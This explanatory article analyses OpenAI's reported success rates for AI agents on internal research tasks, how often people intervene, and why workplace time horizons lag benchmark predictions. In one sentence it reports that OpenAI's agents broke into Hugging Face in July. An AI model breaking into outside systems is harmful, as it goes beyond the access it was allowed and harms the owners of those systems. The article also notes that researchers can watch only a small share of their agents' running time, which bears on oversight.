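Agents' success rates vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents completed 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The figures cover August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for several broader categories, and the Russian technology site iXBT adds two more kinds of work in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

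| Kind of work | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The broad categories may overlap with the narrower ones, and the kinds of work probably differ in length. Still, the ranking suggests that good external feedback isn't always enough for agents to succeed. Programmers can test serving code, and a training run that fails to start usually produces an error message, yet agents did poorly on both. One possible reason is that this work depends on many systems, so an error message may not show which one caused the error, as in Carlini's compiler project.

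These differences also make the rise since March harder to interpret. Suppose employees request only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents always complete 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% of requests to 40%, the average success rate rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved.

Researchers changed what they delegated. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, had grown notably. Some of the company's staff also moved into safety work, particularly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

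The comparison could also understate the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may hand over harder tasks of the same length. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI itself cautioned that changes in delegation may have affected the comparison. The company could measure the improvement more directly by having the March and October agents attempt the same sample of old requests.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier supports the high success rate for technical questions. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no shift to other channels run by people. These declines don't show how often the agents' answers were right.

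### How often people step in

According to OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours during the previous six months. In March, agents completed 13% of such tasks alone. If the same proportion held that month, agents completed more than 26% in total, with or without human help. This is only a rough guide to how much people contributed, because it combines two reports with different methods.

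A researcher might intervene to tell an agent that its diagnosis is wrong, a meta-level correction that the agent failed to make itself. But the researcher might also mention a file that the original request left out, or decide that the task should be done differently. The published proportion doesn't separate corrections from these other interventions. It also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often people intervened and the task still failed.

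Some agents that got help would have recovered without it. In *When to Intervene?*, agents that repaired an error on desktop tasks usually did so within two steps of recognizing it. A person watching could easily step in before then. OpenAI's November figures wouldn't count the task as an autonomous success if someone did, even if the agent had been about to fix the problem. A company could estimate how often this happens by delaying people's messages by a few steps in a random sample of low-risk runs.

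People can't watch most of what their agents do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher ran 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only watching agents could watch about ten minutes of each hour they ran.

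People therefore probably find many mistakes only after an agent has reported that it is finished. TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can contain errors that need substantial human correction. Some researchers complained of "AI slop," low-quality output that they had to review closely before using at a larger scale. If the classifier counted some of this work as successful, the published rates are too high.

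Researchers still value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A larger survey asked what people would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical and made by people who build the agents, so other workers may choose differently.

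An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. If it completes 46% of three-hour tasks, each attempt saves an average of 83 minutes of work, so delegating saves a person time if writing the request and checking the result take less than that. This partially answers Marcus and Davis, who compared such an agent to an employee who would soon be fired. The calculation leaves out what the agent costs to run and the harm from mistakes the person misses, either of which could outweigh the time saved.

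### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that the well-known time-horizon charts badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google estimate comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

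Naam compares both figures with 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks agents could complete by a factor of more than 100.

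He also argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. At work, requests can be vague and tools can break. Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Without that adjustment, his estimate would be shorter than 16 minutes.

Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly from end to end. It finds that some parts of the work are being automated but people remain involved. This agrees with Naam's view that agents can't do research alone. It doesn't directly support a nine-minute horizon, because other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, can also keep research from speeding up much.

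### What could explain the gap

Naam's benchmark figures are predictions based on a rule of thumb, derived from older models, that links the index to METR's 80% horizons. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, while the predicted nine hours is 33 times that figure. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview, and METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours. The nine-hour prediction is therefore plausible, and replacing it with measurements probably wouldn't narrow the gap much.

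The human times may explain much more of the gap. METR's own engineers worked five to 18 times faster than contractors who were new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, a 16-minute task on OpenAI's scale could be anything from 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam considers this explanation but puts the difference in human times at no more than tenfold, which would leave at least a threefold gap.

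However, the whole correction may not apply. The estimates are of the time "a human" would take, and a classifier that sees only the request and the agent's work may be estimating the time for a generic skilled programmer. If so, both scales already describe someone with little context, and familiarity with the project explains much less. OpenAI could check by asking some of its researchers, and then newcomers, to do the same sample of tasks.

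Random errors in OpenAI's estimated times would also flatten the success curve and so shorten the 80% horizon in particular. METR's human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 14-fold.

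Unclear requests have a large effect on the 80% horizon because they cause failures at every length. The table repeats the rough calculation from OpenAI's October figures, assuming that some share of requests were too vague or broken for any agent to complete, and gives horizons for only the remaining requests.

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
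| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

The first row happens to match Naam's figure, but his is adjusted for impossible requests and this one isn't. If a fifth of requests were impossible, METR's seven to ten hours would be about 9 to 14 times the 80% horizon in the last row. That difference is within the range METR found between contractors and its own engineers.

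Impossible requests and familiarity with the project could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if both effects were large. Nobody has published measurements of either effect at OpenAI. It remains uncertain whether agents do worse at real work than at benchmark tasks of truly equal length.

Some of these explanations make little difference to a manager. An agent that fails because the request was vague has still failed, and a researcher cares how long a task would take them, not how long it would take a newcomer. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over tasks of that length with 80% confidence. But he goes too far in calling the charts wrong, since he concedes that they may be accurate about the benchmark.

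Kwa and colleagues opened METR's original paper by noting that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance was unclear. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review observed that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart because its measures are complex.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. The rough calculation from the March and October figures suggests the same at 80% success. At 50%, however, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with about fourfold at METR's November pace.

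These two growth rates can differ if agents are learning to do some long tasks while still failing many short ones. Vague requests and broken tools would have this effect, because a better model can't always overcome them. So would an increase in harder requests. The data cover only a few months, and the tasks changed during that time, so we can't tell whether workplace reliability is really improving so slowly.

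If workplace horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents at work would reach today's benchmark-based prediction, a 33-fold increase, in about 18 months. If the horizons doubled every five months, as the 50% horizon at OpenAI does, it would take about two years. Progress would be slower than either estimate if the 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as it seems to have since March. In that case, to reach nine hours, agents would have to fail less often on short, ordinary requests, partly by getting better at noticing when a request is unclear and asking about it before starting.
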